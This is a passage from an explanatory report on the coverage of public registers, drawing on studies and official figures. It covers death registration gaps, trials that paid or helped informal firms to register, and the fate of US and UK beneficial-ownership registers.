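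Vala, Bera and colleagues (2026), in *Gender differentials in death registration completeness in Gujarat, India*, compared registered death rates in Gujarat with rates from an independent government sample. The registered rate was 45 per cent of the sample's rate for baby girls and 56 per cent for baby boys. Babies own no property, so differences in ownership cannot explain the gap. Vala and colleagues link it to a preference for sons. At most adult ages they found no clear shortfall for women, although the sample is too small to rule one out.

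Several other countries have no such gap. *Completeness of death registration in Ghana* estimates coverage of 56.8 per cent for men and 56.2 per cent for women between 2010 and 2021, though women's coverage is well below men's in some regions and well above it in others. In Egypt, according to *Spatial analysis of completeness of death registration in Egypt*, coverage is 96 per cent and slightly higher for women than for men. *Population perspectives and demographic methods to strengthen CRVS systems* describes research in Dakar, Senegal, which found that poverty and little schooling were the main correlates of unregistered deaths, with no notable difference by sex. Having nothing to claim is therefore a good explanation for the missing deaths of children and probably of the poor. It is a plausible explanation for those of women in South Asia, but no study cited here has tested it directly.

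### Burial permits and reports from health workers

When families need a death certificate before a burial, rich and poor have the same reason to register the death. The Maldives, the Northern Mariana Islands, the Philippines and Türkiye have laws that require this. The share of countries meeting their targets for issuing death certificates on time rose from two-thirds in 2015 to three-quarters in 2024, and ESCAP credits these laws with part of that progress. ESCAP gives no figures from before and after each law, although Karlinsky estimates coverage above 90 per cent in the Philippines.

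Such a rule works only if somebody can refuse the burial. In Bangladesh, mainly the big cities issue burial permits, so a permit rule would have little effect on village funerals. In Ghana, some families register deaths because of burial requirements, but more than 40 per cent of deaths still go unregistered.

Health workers can also report deaths, so that registration doesn't depend on the family's motives. Brazil's health register works this way, and in Maranhão its coverage was much higher than that of the civil registry, which relies on families. In Matlab, hospitals had no efficient way to notify the registrar, and coverage was below 33 per cent even for deaths in health facilities. Only about one in five deaths there happened in a facility, so families would still have to report most deaths even if hospitals reported all of theirs. In Sri Lanka, village officers report deaths at home,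 and Karlinsky puts the country's coverage above 90 per cent.

Some countries have improved quickly. According to ESCAP, death registration coverage in Bangladesh and Indonesia was below 10 per cent in 2015, and by 2024 it had reached 43 per cent in Bangladesh and 57 per cent in Indonesia. *Progress Made on Civil Registration and Vital Statistics* (ESCAP, 2025) counts 30 countries and territories that register more than 90 per cent of deaths within a year, up from 17 in 2015. Peru modernised its system, and its coverage appears to have risen from 64 per cent in 2015 to 96 per cent in 2019, though the two estimates use different denominators. None of these figures shows the effect of any single measure.

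### Japan's missing centenarians

Some households lose money by reporting a death. In July 2010, the mummified body of Sogen Kato, born in 1899, was found at his home in Tokyo. He may have been dead for more than 30 years, and his relatives had repeatedly turned away officials who wanted to check on him, according to The Japan Times' *Long dead shut ins corpse found kin probed for fraud* (2010). The state had paid him about 9.5 million yen in survivor's pension since his wife died six years earlier. Reporting his death would have ended these payments.

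The case set off a nationwide search. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Justice Ministry checked the family registers, which record births, marriages and deaths, and could not trace 234,354 people listed as at least 100 years old. Hundreds of them would have been 150 or older, according to the BBC's *More than 230,000 Japanese centenarians 'missing'*.

Pension fraud can explain only a small part of this. The Japan Times' *How did the missing elderly slip through the cracks* (2010) cites a health ministry estimate that the state was paying pensions to about 800 missing people aged 85 or older. Japan has a separate register that lists residents by current address. By February 2011 the health ministry had counted 584 missing centenarians on it. Only 77 were receiving pensions, and 31 of those turned out to be alive.

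In most cases, probably nobody planned to hide a death. Some of the missing may have died in the Second World War or the turmoil after it, and others may have emigrated. Families also lost touch. The daughter of Fusa Furuya, who would have been 113, had last spoken to her in 1986 and assumed she had moved in with a brother.

A coverage figure does not reveal this kind of error, because it measures only what is missing from a register and not the entries that should have ended. The untraceable centenarians amounted to about 0.5 per cent of the births recorded between 1872 and 1910. But as of September 2010, officials had confirmed only 44,449 living centenarians in Japan. If all of them were also in the family registers, 234,354 of the 278,803 entries for people of that age, or 84 per cent, belonged to people whom nobody could find. Reported deaths take people off the list of the living, but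 people whose deaths go unreported stay on it and make up a growing share of the oldest entries. The same would happen to a list of AI systems if their owners did not have to report retiring them.

The United States has a similar problem. The public broadcaster PBS reported on an audit of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays old-age pensions. The agency's 2013 records included 6.5 million people born before 1901 with no date of death, many of whom had never received benefits. *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, explains that the agency matches incoming death reports against its payment records, so it may more easily miss the death of someone it never paid.

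Old entries are hard to clean up because officials normally need proof of death, and nobody has supplied any. The Social Security Administration had corrected more than 200,000 records, but fixing all of them would have been slow and expensive. Japan's government told its regional legal offices to delete people aged 120 or older whom they could not trace. The Justice Ministry had found 77,118 such people, and the rule left about 157,000 younger names on the registers. South Korea and Türkiye have linked their databases so that registering a death also updates other public and private systems. This prevents one register from listing a person as alive after another has recorded the death, but somebody still has to report the death.

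## Small businesses: experiments in getting firms to register

Reporting a death cost some Japanese families a pension, but for most families, registering a birth or a death takes only a fee and a trip. Owners of small businesses have more to lose, because registration can bring taxes, inspections and renewal fees for as long as the business lasts. Most small businesses in poor countries are unregistered. *How should the government bring small firms into the formal system?* (Campos, Goldstein and McKenzie) cites a survey from 2004–05 in which 93 per cent of firms in Malawi were not on the business register. *Formalizing the informal sector in Ghana* (Asuming, Dzansi and Telli, 2025) reports that the share of Ghanaian businesses that were formal fell from 9.1 per cent in 2014 to 7.7 per cent in 2024, although the government had been making registration easier.

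Informal firms are businesses that operate without registering with the state. Many are only partly informal. A city may license shops, a registrar may record business names, and a tax authority may issue tax numbers. An owner can deal with one of these offices and avoid the others.

Economists have two main explanations for why firms don't register. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto argued in 1989 that burdensome rules shut out owners who would like to register. If so, cheaper and faster registration should bring them in. Others, such as the economist William Maloney, think that owners compare the costs and benefits and that many sensibly stay out. *The demand for, and consequences of, formalization among informal firms* (De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2012) calls these the exclusion view and the exit view. Governments have mostly acted on de Soto's view. Between 2004 and 2009, three-quarters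 of the countries in the World Bank's Doing Business survey made registering a business easier in at least one way.

The evidence on small firms is better than that on births and deaths because much of it comes from randomised trials. Researchers randomly choose which firms receive an offer and which form a control group that receives nothing. The groups are alike on average, so if one registers much more often, the offer is the likely cause.

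### The price of registration in Sri Lanka

In 2009, De Mel and colleagues tried to find out how much they would have to pay owners to register their firms. They recruited 520 firms with 1 to 14 paid employees in Colombo and Kandy, Sri Lanka's two largest cities, and divided them into a control group and four other groups, each of about 104 firms. Owners in the four other groups received a brochure about registering with the local government office that records businesses for tax purposes. The researchers promised one of these groups 1,000 rupees to cover the fee. They offered the other three 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 rupees (about 88, 175 or 350 dollars) for registering within a few months. The median firm made a profit of 25,000 rupees a month.

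| Offer (rupees) | Months of median profit | Firms that registered | Effect among firms that received the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 2 | – |
| 1,000, to repay the fee | 0.04 | 1 | none |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 16 | about a fifth |
| 20,000 | 0.8 | 13 | about a fifth |
| 40,000 | 1.6 | 30 | 48 per cent |

The last column leaves out firms that never received the offer. All 520 owners had said they were unregistered, but of the 415 firms due to receive an offer, 106 turned out to have a registration already, sometimes in the name of a relative who no longer ran the business or for an earlier address. Others had closed, moved or registered on their own. Owners' answers are therefore a rough guide to how many firms are missing from a register, and some of the register's entries are out of date.

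Owners were also poor at predicting what they would do. Before the trial, 61 per cent said they would register if somebody paid the cost. When the researchers offered to pay it, 1 firm out of 104 registered.

The larger payments can be used to estimate how much owners expected to lose by registering, after subtracting any benefits and avoided penalties. About a fifth of owners put this loss below 10,000 rupees, and roughly another quarter put it between 20,000 and 40,000. The rest wanted more or could not register at all. The typical owner therefore wanted slightly more than 40,000 rupees, over forty times the fee. Offering 20,000 rupees attracted no more firms than offering 10,000, but this probably means little because only about 60 firms received each offer.

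An expected yearly cost could explain such a high price. An owner who expects registration to cost 8,000 rupees a year indefinitely, and who discounts future costs at 20 per cent a year, would want 8,000 / 0.20 = 40,000 rupees today. The discount rate is an assumption, but 8,000 rupees is also what owners typically guessed when De Mel and colleagues asked how much tax a business owner would pay on an annual income of 400,000 rupees. The correct answer was 3,400 rupees, and half of the owners would not guess. A firm with the median profit of 300,000 rupees a year owed no income tax.

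When the researchers asked owners about the disadvantages of registering, 46 per cent mentioned taxes or visits from tax officials, and only 13 per cent thought the initial cost was high. A quarter feared having to make social security payments for their workers, though those payments depended on a separate registration. Owners had little to fear from staying unregistered, since less than 1 per cent had paid a fine or bribe for it in the past year.

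Of the 29 owners who were offered 40,000 rupees and did not register in time, 14 had started the process and then learned that they needed permission from whoever owned the land under their business, often the government or a temple. Nine still thought registration was not worth it, and only two of them changed their minds when the researchers doubled the offer. The other six had wanted more time or had misunderstood the offer. Excluding the 14 firms with land problems, two-thirds of the owners accepted the 40,000-rupee offer.

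### Fees, forms and advice

A much more generous offer failed in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. *A Helping Hand or the Long Arm of the Law?* (De Andrade, Bruhn and McKenzie, 2013) describes an experiment run with the state government on 1,348 firms. One group of 331 owners received an 18-page brochure on registration. Another 328 received the brochure and a waiver of fees and first-year charges worth 366 to 504 reais (about 183 to 250 dollars). They also got a free accountant for a year, which would normally cost 3,600 reais. The remaining 689 firms were the control group.

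One firm took up the free offer. Registration in the group that received the offer was about 3 percentage points lower than in the control group, where 8 to 10 per cent of firms registered. The brochure may have accidentally caused this. It explained the standard tax regime and the need for an accountant but left out a simpler category for very small businesses, which the government opened to more firms during the trial.

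The offer covered only the first year, so an owner who accepted the free accountant would have had to start paying one a year later. For the median firm, being formal cost about 750 reais a year. A somewhat larger firm with two employees had to have an accountant, and being formal cost it around 6,580 reais a year, or 27 per cent of its income.

Ghana's fee is small, 120 cedis or about 8 dollars, but each region has only one registration office. Asuming and colleagues randomly divided 2,943 informal firms in and near Accra into four groups. They explained the benefits of registration to 633 owners and offered to pay the fee for another 630. A third group of 632 had to pay the fee themselves, but research assistants helped them fill in the forms, took them to the office and brought back the certificate. The remaining 1,048 firms were the control group.

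Help with the paperwork raised registration by 7.2 percentage points. Paying the fee raised it by 1.9 points and explaining the benefits raised it by 1.5, but either increase could be due to chance. Owners who registered without help complained about queues, distance and confusing requirements. The trial therefore suggests that lost working time deters more owners than the fee does. But the researchers reached only 69 per cent of the firms again, and they relied on owners to say whether they had registered.

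Even effective help leaves most firms unregistered. Asuming and colleagues had first visited 3,311 firms in these areas and found 11 per cent registered. If the same help reached all the unregistered firms and worked equally well, coverage would rise to about 17 per cent. In follow-up interviews with 24 owners, those who had turned down an offer most often mentioned taxes, because in Ghana registering a business also means registering for tax. Others disliked having to renew every year. Owners who had registered said the tax authority had not visited them yet.

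Benin introduced a simple legal status for small businesses that was free, took one day to obtain and included tax registration. Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues (2016), in *Can Enhancing the Benefits of Formalization Induce Informal Firms to Become Formal?*, then tested it on 3,596 informal firms in Cotonou, the largest city. Among firms that received no visit or offer, 2.3 per cent registered over two years.

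Advisers visited 301 owners, explained the new status and helped with the forms if needed, which raised registration by 9.6 percentage points. For 899 firms, the offer also included business training and help with opening a bank account, which raised registration by 13 points. The full package, offered to 1,199 firms, added help in disputes with the tax administration and raised registration by 16.3 points. The extra services clearly attracted some owners, but more than 80 per cent of the firms offered the full package still did not register.

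Benhassine and colleagues later gave half of the control group the same leaflets without an adviser, and this had no detectable effect. In Bangladesh, business owners who were given information said they knew more about the procedure but were no more likely to register, according to *Encouraging micro and small enterprises to formalize*, a 2022 review by the research centre J-PAL. Another trial of information is planned for Paraguay, which has a simplified regime for small businesses. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Behavioral factors and determinants of formalization* (2025), does not yet include results.

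Some owners in Benin may have lacked the documents to register. The procedure required a passport or national identity card, which only 54 per cent of informal owners had, whereas 85 per cent had a birth certificate. Accepting birth certificates would remove this obstacle for many people but might not bring in many firms, because only 0.6 per cent of the control group mentioned missing identification as a main reason for staying informal. About a third saw no benefit in registering, a similar share found the process too costly, complicated or slow, and a quarter did not want to pay more tax.

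### Separating registration from tax

In Malawi, an owner could obtain a business registration certificate without registering for tax. The certificate allowed the firm to open a business bank account and apply for government support, and brought no yearly fees or taxes. Owners had to apply to another agency for a tax number, and the two agencies did not share their lists. Campos and colleagues could therefore test how owners responded to each kind of registration.

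An experiment in Malawi recruited 3,002 informal firms in Lilongwe and Blantyre and offered 2,245 of them free help with the business certificate. A team visited each owner, filled in the form, took the photograph, paid the fee and later delivered the certificate. For 745 firms this was the whole offer. Another 293 were also offered help getting a tax number, and 1,207 were also invited to information sessions at a bank. The other 757 firms were the control group.

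Of the owners offered only the business certificate, 75 per cent obtained it. Of those offered both the certificate and a tax number, 69 per cent took the certificate but only about 4 per cent took the tax number. In later surveys, this second group was no more likely than the control group to have a tax number, so the few who took one would probably have registered for tax anyway.

The same owners received the same kind of help with both registrations, and most accepted the certificate but refused the tax number. This is the clearest evidence that the lasting liability matters more than the fee. The certificate cost 1.30 dollars when the study began, plus about 32 dollars in bus fares for an owner in Lilongwe, since the office was in Blantyre. The tax number was free, but it obliged the average firm to pay about 20 dollars in tax each month, nearly a tenth of its profit, and to make a monthly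 trip to the tax office that cost another 7 dollars. Together these came to more than 320 dollars a year.

The high acceptance rate does not show that owners valued the certificate much. Registering took them only the time to answer a few questions, and 28 per cent had said beforehand that they saw no benefit in having a certificate. A small expected benefit is enough when registration is this easy and leads to no later burdens. In the control group, which got no help, only 8 per cent had a certificate in the follow-up surveys.

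In Lima, too, owners were fairly willing to register when registration did not involve national taxes. Researchers offered firms information and repaid the fee for a municipal licence. De Mel and colleagues write that about a quarter of the firms obtained one, while Benhassine and colleagues put the share at 10 to 12 per cent. Neither figure is very reliable, because the researchers lost contact with more than half of their sample. A third of the owners who did not get a licence mentioned problems with other rules, such as zoning.

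Brazil cut the cost of registration and the tax at different times. In 2009 it introduced a programme for entrepreneurs with at most one employee, known by its Portuguese initials, MEI. Registration became free and moved online. The government also replaced existing taxes with a fixed monthly payment, but most eligible owners would have paid no less than before, because the payment was high relative to their income. In April 2011 the government cut the main part of the payment from 11 to 5 per cent of the minimum wage.

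*Do Entry Regulation and Taxes Hinder Firm Creation and Formalization?* (Rocha, Ulyssea and Rachter, 2014) compared entrepreneurs in eligible and ineligible industries before and after each change. Free registration alone had no effect. Halving the monthly payment raised the registered share by 2.3 percentage points from a base of 27 per cent. The government did not choose the eligible industries at random, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but it agrees with the results from Malawi.

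*Formalizing microentrepreneurs through targeted tax systems* (Farias and Hsu Rocha, 2026) used national business registry data to study the same programme and found a large increase in the creation of formal firms. J-PAL, citing an earlier version of the paper, puts the rise in registrations at 76 per cent. But Rocha and colleagues found no new businesses, only existing ones that registered. The two studies may disagree less than it seems. Rocha and colleagues followed individuals in a survey and could see whether they were already in business, while in a registry, an informal shop that has traded for ten years looks new when it registers. A large percentage rise in yearly registrations can also mean only a small change in the share of entrepreneurs who are registered.

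Registering under the programme also gave entrepreneurs access to pensions, maternity pay and disability insurance. Some may have registered for these benefits, just as some Brazilian parents probably registered births to qualify for payments. The table compares the Brazilian reform with the smaller trials.

| Place | Register | Measure | Effect on registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Business register | Information | None |
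| Bangladesh | Tax authority | Visits by tax officials | Increase only among firms with higher revenue |
| Colombia | Tax authority and chamber of commerce | Free registration and meetings with chamber staff | 5.5 percentage points, gone after a year |
| Lima, Peru | Municipal licence | Information and repaid fee | 10 to 25 per cent of firms registered |
| Brazil, 2009 | Tax and social security | Free online registration | None |
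| Brazil, 2011 | Tax and social security | Monthly payment roughly halved | 2.3 percentage points |

Colombia is the only place in the table where researchers report that an effect later disappeared. Owners there tried operating formally, but J-PAL concludes that many did not find it worth continuing. A count of new registrations soon after a campaign can therefore overstate the lasting gain in coverage.

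### Visits from inspectors

De Andrade and colleagues also tested enforcement in Belo Horizonte. They gave municipal inspectors a list of 577 firms, chosen at random from those a street survey had marked as possibly informal. Inspectors were to check each firm's municipal licence and give unlicensed owners 30 to 45 days to register. After that, they could fine owners who had not registered and close their businesses.

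Being on the list raised registration by only 2 to 4 percentage points, although state government officials had predicted that a quarter of these firms would register. Inspectors found 387 of the 577 firms open, and 170 of those had a licence, although some licences had expired. Many control firms were also inspected that year. In the follow-up survey, 47 per cent of control firms reported a visit from a municipal inspector, only 13.5 percentage points less than firms on the list.

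An actual visit must therefore have a larger effect than being on the list. If being on the list raises the chance of a visit by 13.5 percentage points and the chance of registration by 3 points, each additional visit raises the chance of registration by about 3 / 0.135 = 22 points. De Andrade and colleagues' estimates range from 21 to 27 points, but they are imprecise, and some are not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

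The visits increased municipal licences, which the inspectors could enforce, but not tax registrations. Most of the firms that responded seem to have been partly formal already. Inspectors reported finding many firms closed when they returned, but the follow-up survey found no more permanent closures among the inspected firms than in the control group. Neighbouring firms were no more likely to register, probably because they did not notice the inspections.

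In the Bangladeshi trial, officials told owners how the government punishes failure to register for tax, and only firms with higher revenue responded. A threat may work better on larger firms because they have more to lose or because officials are more likely to come back to them. Registrars of company owners have an easier start because they already have a list of the companies that must file, while an inspector looking for informal firms has to go from street to street.

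### What registered firms gained, and what each registration cost

Most firms gained little from registering. In Sri Lanka, De Mel and colleagues interviewed owners three times, between 15 and 31 months after the offers. Firms that registered because of the payments earned up to 13,700 rupees a month more on average, compared with mean profits of 30,500 in the control group. But a few fast-growing firms account for almost all of this gain. One was a sawmill that could now put a forest service stamp on its receipts, which let customers take the wood across municipal boundaries. Two others were vehicle repair shops that became official distributors of parts. Registered firms advertised more and used more receipt books, but were no more likely to have a business loan or sell to the government. Thirty-six per cent of the owners said they had not seen any benefits yet.

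Benhassine and colleagues found no increase in sales, profits or employment in Benin, though so few firms registered that the trial could have missed a moderate gain. Newly registered firms paid about 32 dollars less in tax, because the government exempted them for the first year.

In Malawi, the certificate alone did not raise profits either. Firms whose owners were also invited to the bank sessions had 20 per cent higher sales and 15 per cent higher profits than the control group. At the sessions, owners learned how to use a business account and could open one on the spot. Of those invited, 64 per cent did so. Owners with only the certificate rarely opened an account, although they were now entitled to one. The trial had no group that attended the sessions without also getting help to register, so the training itself may explain part of the gain. Campos and colleagues think better access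 to finance explains most of the gain.

The cost of each extra registration depends heavily on how many owners accept. In Benin, visits by advisers cost 119 dollars for each firm in the group and raised registration by 9.6 percentage points, so each extra registration cost about 1,240 dollars (119 / 0.096). The table compares this with the other programmes.

| Programme | Dollars per registration | Gain to the firm |
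|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, payment of 40,000 rupees | About 350 (payment only) | Large for a few firms |
| Benin, visits and extra services | 1,237 to 2,217 | No measurable gain in profit |
| Malawi, help with tax-free certificate | 27 | None without the bank session |
| Belo Horizonte, inspections | About 570 to 1,130 | Not reported |

The figure for Malawi includes every firm that accepted help, including some that would have registered anyway. Each offer cost 22 dollars, and the follow-up surveys found that offering the certificate alone raised registration by 52 percentage points. That works out to about 42 dollars per extra registration, still far less than anywhere else. In Benin, advisers had to trace individual firms all over the city, so a programme that went street by street might cost less.

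Governments can seldom expect the taxes from such small firms to cover these costs. A research summary from CEPR, a network of economists, reports that Benin's government would need many decades to recover its spending, even if every newly registered firm paid all the tax it owed. Brazil's MEI programme lost money because it added 2.56 reais in social security costs for each real it collected, according to VoxDev's *Does making formality less costly actually pay off?* (2026), an article on Farias and Hsu Rocha's research. Average earnings did not rise, but the spending gave entrepreneurs pensions and other benefits they had lacked.

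Inspections look better in de Andrade and colleagues' calculation. They estimate that a newly registered firm pays between 1,140 and 2,280 reais a year in tax, about what it cost to get one more firm to register. This is probably too optimistic, because the inspections did not increase tax registrations and firms that were already partly formal may have been paying some of this tax before.

### Red tape or choice

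The trials support the exit view in places where registration leads to tax. Removing the fee did not increase registration in Sri Lanka, Belo Horizonte or the first phase of Brazil's reform, and most firms that did register earned no more than before. De Mel and colleagues conclude that most owners stay out for good reasons, while a few would benefit from registering. *Informality* (Ulyssea, 2020), a review of the wider literature, finds that lowering the costs of being formal does little to reduce informality and that enforcing registration works best. VoxDev describes the evidence on making formality cheaper as mixed and refers readers to a newer review, also titled *Informality* (Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues, 2025).

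De Soto's view still explains some of the results. In Malawi, most firms accepted a certificate when somebody brought it to them, but having to fill in a form and make a trip had kept them from getting one themselves. In Ghana, help with paperwork led more firms to register even though owners had to pay the fee. In Sri Lanka, missing land documents stopped half of the owners who did not take the largest payment. Red tape matters most when owners have little to gain or fear from registering, and simpler forms change few decisions when owners expect to pay tax for years.

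Owners may, however, be basing their choice on wrong beliefs. Most of the Sri Lankan owners who guessed their taxes overestimated them, and owners in Belo Horizonte thought the tax rate was about 20 per cent when it was between 4 and 8. Correcting these beliefs could still make a difference, even though the information campaigns failed. In Belo Horizonte, hardly any owners knew the tax rate even after receiving the brochure, so the trial did not test how well-informed owners would behave.

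Separating business registration from tax registration avoids the problem only as long as owners trust that the two are separate. Malawi's government has been planning to integrate its registers and bring more businesses into the tax system. If the business certificate starts to lead to tax bills, owners may become as reluctant to register as those in Ghana, where a single registration already covers both. Exempting the smallest firms from tax would be another way to reassure owners. Malawi changed its tax law in 2021 so that firms with annual turnover below 4 million kwacha owe no tax, and Campos and colleagues calculate that the exemption would have covered 90 per cent of the firms in their trial.

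## Company owners: registration under threat of daily fines

Unlike an informal shop, a company does not exist until somebody files the papers that create it. But those papers often leave out the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Criminals exploit this by holding money and property through shell companies, which do no real business.

A register of beneficial owners can miss owners because companies do not file, because they file entries that satisfy the law without naming a real owner, or because the government stops requiring them to file. The American register had received about half of the expected reports when the government exempted almost every company. In the United Kingdom, most foreign companies that own property have registered, but the public cannot find out who ultimately owns most of the properties.

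### Half of the expected reports

The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. It required corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The requirement also covered foreign companies registered to do business in a US state. A beneficial owner was anyone who had substantial control over the company or owned at least 25 per cent of it. The company had to give each owner's name, date of birth and address, and an image of an identity document. Only authorised agencies and banks could use the register.

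FinCEN expected 32,556,929 companies to file, according to *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. This number excluded 23 exempt categories, such as banks, insurers, and companies that have a US office, more than 20 full-time employees and over $5 million in yearly receipts. Most exempt companies already reported to another regulator, so the new requirement fell mainly on small companies.

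Companies formed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file. Those formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30. Under the act, a company that wilfully failed to report could be fined up to 500 dollars a day, before adjustment for inflation. Courts could also impose a criminal fine of up to 10,000 dollars and up to two years in prison. The table compares the number of reports FinCEN received with the number it expected.

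| Date | Reports filed (millions) | Share of the 32.6 million expected (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2024 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mid-2024 | 2.7 | 8 |
| Early November 2024 | 6.5 | 20 |
| Early December 2024 | 9.5 | 29 |
| Late January 2025 | About 16 | Nearly 50 |
| March 2026 | 16.4 | 50 |

Companies filed the first 100,000 reports within days, according to Independent Banker's *Beneficial ownership reports to FinCEN top 100K*. By the middle of the year, a congressman had called the total "an abysmal number" (Journal of Accountancy, 2024). But most companies still had almost six months left to file, so the early figures count those that filed ahead of time and are weak evidence of disobedience. In The Tax Adviser's *BOI update*, a FinCEN official explained that many of the 6.5 million reports in November came from new companies, which had shorter deadlines. Filing sped up as the main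 deadline approached, reaching a million reports a week in early December, according to PYMNTS's *30% of Small Businesses Have Filed Beneficial Ownership Information Reports*.

Fifty per cent is only a rough figure for coverage. The denominator is a forecast, and some companies may be counted more than once because they had to report again when their details changed. If a tenth of the reports were updates, coverage would be 45 per cent.

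Representative Nydia Velázquez told the same congressional hearing that many businesses did not know about the duty, and she was particularly worried about rural businesses and those whose owners mainly speak a language other than English. Other owners were unsure whether the law applied to them. The Treasury inspector general's *Beneficial Ownership Information Report* (2026) counts more than 355,000 enquiries to FinCEN's contact centre by the end of 2025. FinCEN published answers to over 120 common questions, but it would not tell a company whether it had to file. Meanwhile, fraudsters were sending official-looking forms from an invented government body, which gave owners a reason to distrust real notices.

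One person suggested to the inspector general that companies report their owners in an annual filing. Most states already require periodic filings, so this would have saved owners a separate task. FinCEN had considered and rejected the idea because information passed on by many different authorities would be inconsistent and hard to process.

### How the duty disappeared

A federal court had already excused one group of plaintiffs from the duty in March 2024. On 3 December, four weeks before the main deadline, a court in Texas suspended it nationwide. A second order followed in January 2025, in *Smith v United States Department of the Treasury* (Kernodle, 2025). It granted relief to two people who had formed companies to hold property in Texas, and who argued that Congress had no power to demand information from companies that did no business across state lines.

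The Supreme Court lifted the first order on 23 January 2025, and the Texas court lifted the second on 17 February. FinCEN then set a new deadline of 21 March, according to Law360's *Smith et al v. United States Department of The Treasury et al*. On 2 March, the Treasury announced that it would not fine US citizens or US companies. On 26 March, FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted all US companies.

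So no deadline passed for companies formed before 2024 while the fine was in force. The 50 per cent measures the response to the threat of a fine, and nobody knows how many more companies would have filed if FinCEN had begun collecting fines.

Roughly 6.5 million reports arrived between early December and late January, although court orders suspended the duty for almost all of that time. In CFO Brew's *While courts weigh in, some businesses file beneficial ownership voluntarily* (2025), the cofounder of a company that files such reports said that many clients filed even after the first order. Some had probably prepared their reports already, and they had good reason to think the duty would return. The total hardly grew over the next 14 months. The simplest explanation is that owners will file under a suspended law if they expect the government to enforce it later, and stop once the government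 promises that it won't.

In August 2026 the exemption became permanent. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, the final rule relieves millions of law-abiding owners of a burden without compromising national security. In May, GAO had warned that criminals were still using American shell companies to launder money and had recommended that the Treasury address the gap in its information, but the Treasury disagreed.

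FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has collected about US companies and US persons. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, expect it to do this only once and to keep anything filed after 10 February 2027. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the act itself, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. Three weeks later, 21 attorneys general sued to restore the reporting requirement, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). They have asked the court to stop the deletion, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that it may already have begun. US companies remain exempt while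 the case continues.

Legal coverage is now almost useless as a measure of this register. Only foreign companies still have to file. They submitted about 15,000 of the reports, but official estimates of how many such companies exist differ widely.

| Estimate of companies still covered | Number | Legal coverage with 15,000 reports (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, May 2026 | 20,000 | 75 |
| FinCEN, August 2026 | 28,000 | 54 |
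| GAO, June 2026 | 124,000 | 12 |

Davis Polk's *FinCEN eliminates beneficial ownership reporting requirements for U.S. companies and persons* gives the August estimate, and GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) gives the June one. Whichever is right, 15,000 reports are less than 0.05 per cent of the 32.6 million that FinCEN first expected, and real coverage will be roughly that low after the deletion. A foreigner can also easily avoid the remaining duty by forming a company in the United States, which does not have to report. A foreign company whose owners are all American must still file, but its report does not have to name any of them.

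FinCEN gave six law enforcement agencies access to the register, and three have since left the programme. FinCEN blames the lawsuits and rule changes for a fall in searches, but GAO's figures show a sharp drop in October 2024, two months before the first nationwide order. The duty to register was politically easy to abolish because millions of owners had to do the paperwork, while only a handful of agencies benefited and they seldom searched the results. A future administration could bring the duty back, but Davis Polk doubts that one would want to revive such an unpopular rule.

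### Foreign owners of British property

The UK opened its Register of Overseas Entities in August 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Foreign companies and other entities that own British land have to tell Companies House, the company registrar, who their beneficial owners are. Existing landowners had until 31 January 2023 to register, according to Sovereign Group's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous*. An entity that does not register cannot readily sell its property, because the land registry will not record the buyer as the new owner. The law also allows daily fines.

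The land registry lists each property's owner whether or not that owner has filed with Companies House, so it provides the independent denominator that the American register lacked. *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) compared the two registers in September 2023. It found no matching Companies House entry for the owners of about 15,000 (10 per cent) of the 152,000 properties held by overseas entities in England and Wales. Coverage was therefore about 90 per cent, and perhaps slightly higher if some entities had registered under a different spelling.

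This figure counts properties, so coverage of entities could be lower. Suppose 100 entities own 1,000 properties, and 20 of them, with five properties each, do not register. The register then covers 90 per cent of the properties but only 80 per cent of the entities.

Many entities seem to have filed late. Startup Overseas' *40% of UK Overseas Entities have failed to register their beneficial ownership* reports that two-fifths missed the deadline. The website is a weak source, but late filing would make sense for owners with no immediate plans to sell. The International Bar Association's *UK government consults on access to trust data* reports that more than 27,000 entities had registered by May 2023.

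### Entries that name no real owner

Advani and colleagues found that essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public for 71 per cent of the properties. In over a third of cases, law enforcement did not have it either.

| What the register offered the public | Share of properties (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No matching entry | 10 |
| An entry that reported no beneficial owner | 10 |
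| An entry with other essential information missing or withheld | 51 |
| The essential information | 29 |

Trusts account for some of the missing information. In a trust, a settlor hands property to a trustee, who legally owns it but must manage it for somebody else. The register may name a professional trustee who has no personal stake in the house. Companies House usually receives the settlor's name but does not publish it. An owner can also have a nominee hold shares on their behalf. According to *Catch me if you can*, a summary by CAGE, the research centre that published the study, neither nominees nor trustees who held shares had to tell Companies House in 2023 whom they were acting for.

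César Poux, one of the researchers, told LSE that some owners were breaking the rules but that flawed legislation caused most of the problems. Stricter enforcement would do little to fix most of these entries, because their owners had already complied with the law.

In the four-step estimate, the British register's main weakness is the content of its entries. Owners had filed for 90 per cent of the properties, but only 32 per cent of those had entries that gave the public the essential information. The public could therefore get that information for about 29 per cent of all the properties (0.90 × 0.32). If every missing entity registered, with entries no better than the existing ones, that share would rise only to 32 per cent.

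The register has also missed some of the people it was created to expose. An MP quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Transparency* (2025) cited research by the campaign group Transparency International UK, which found about £700 million of property linked to sanctioned Russians that the register had not flagged in 2022. But existing owners had until January 2023 to file, so some of that property may not have needed to be registered yet.

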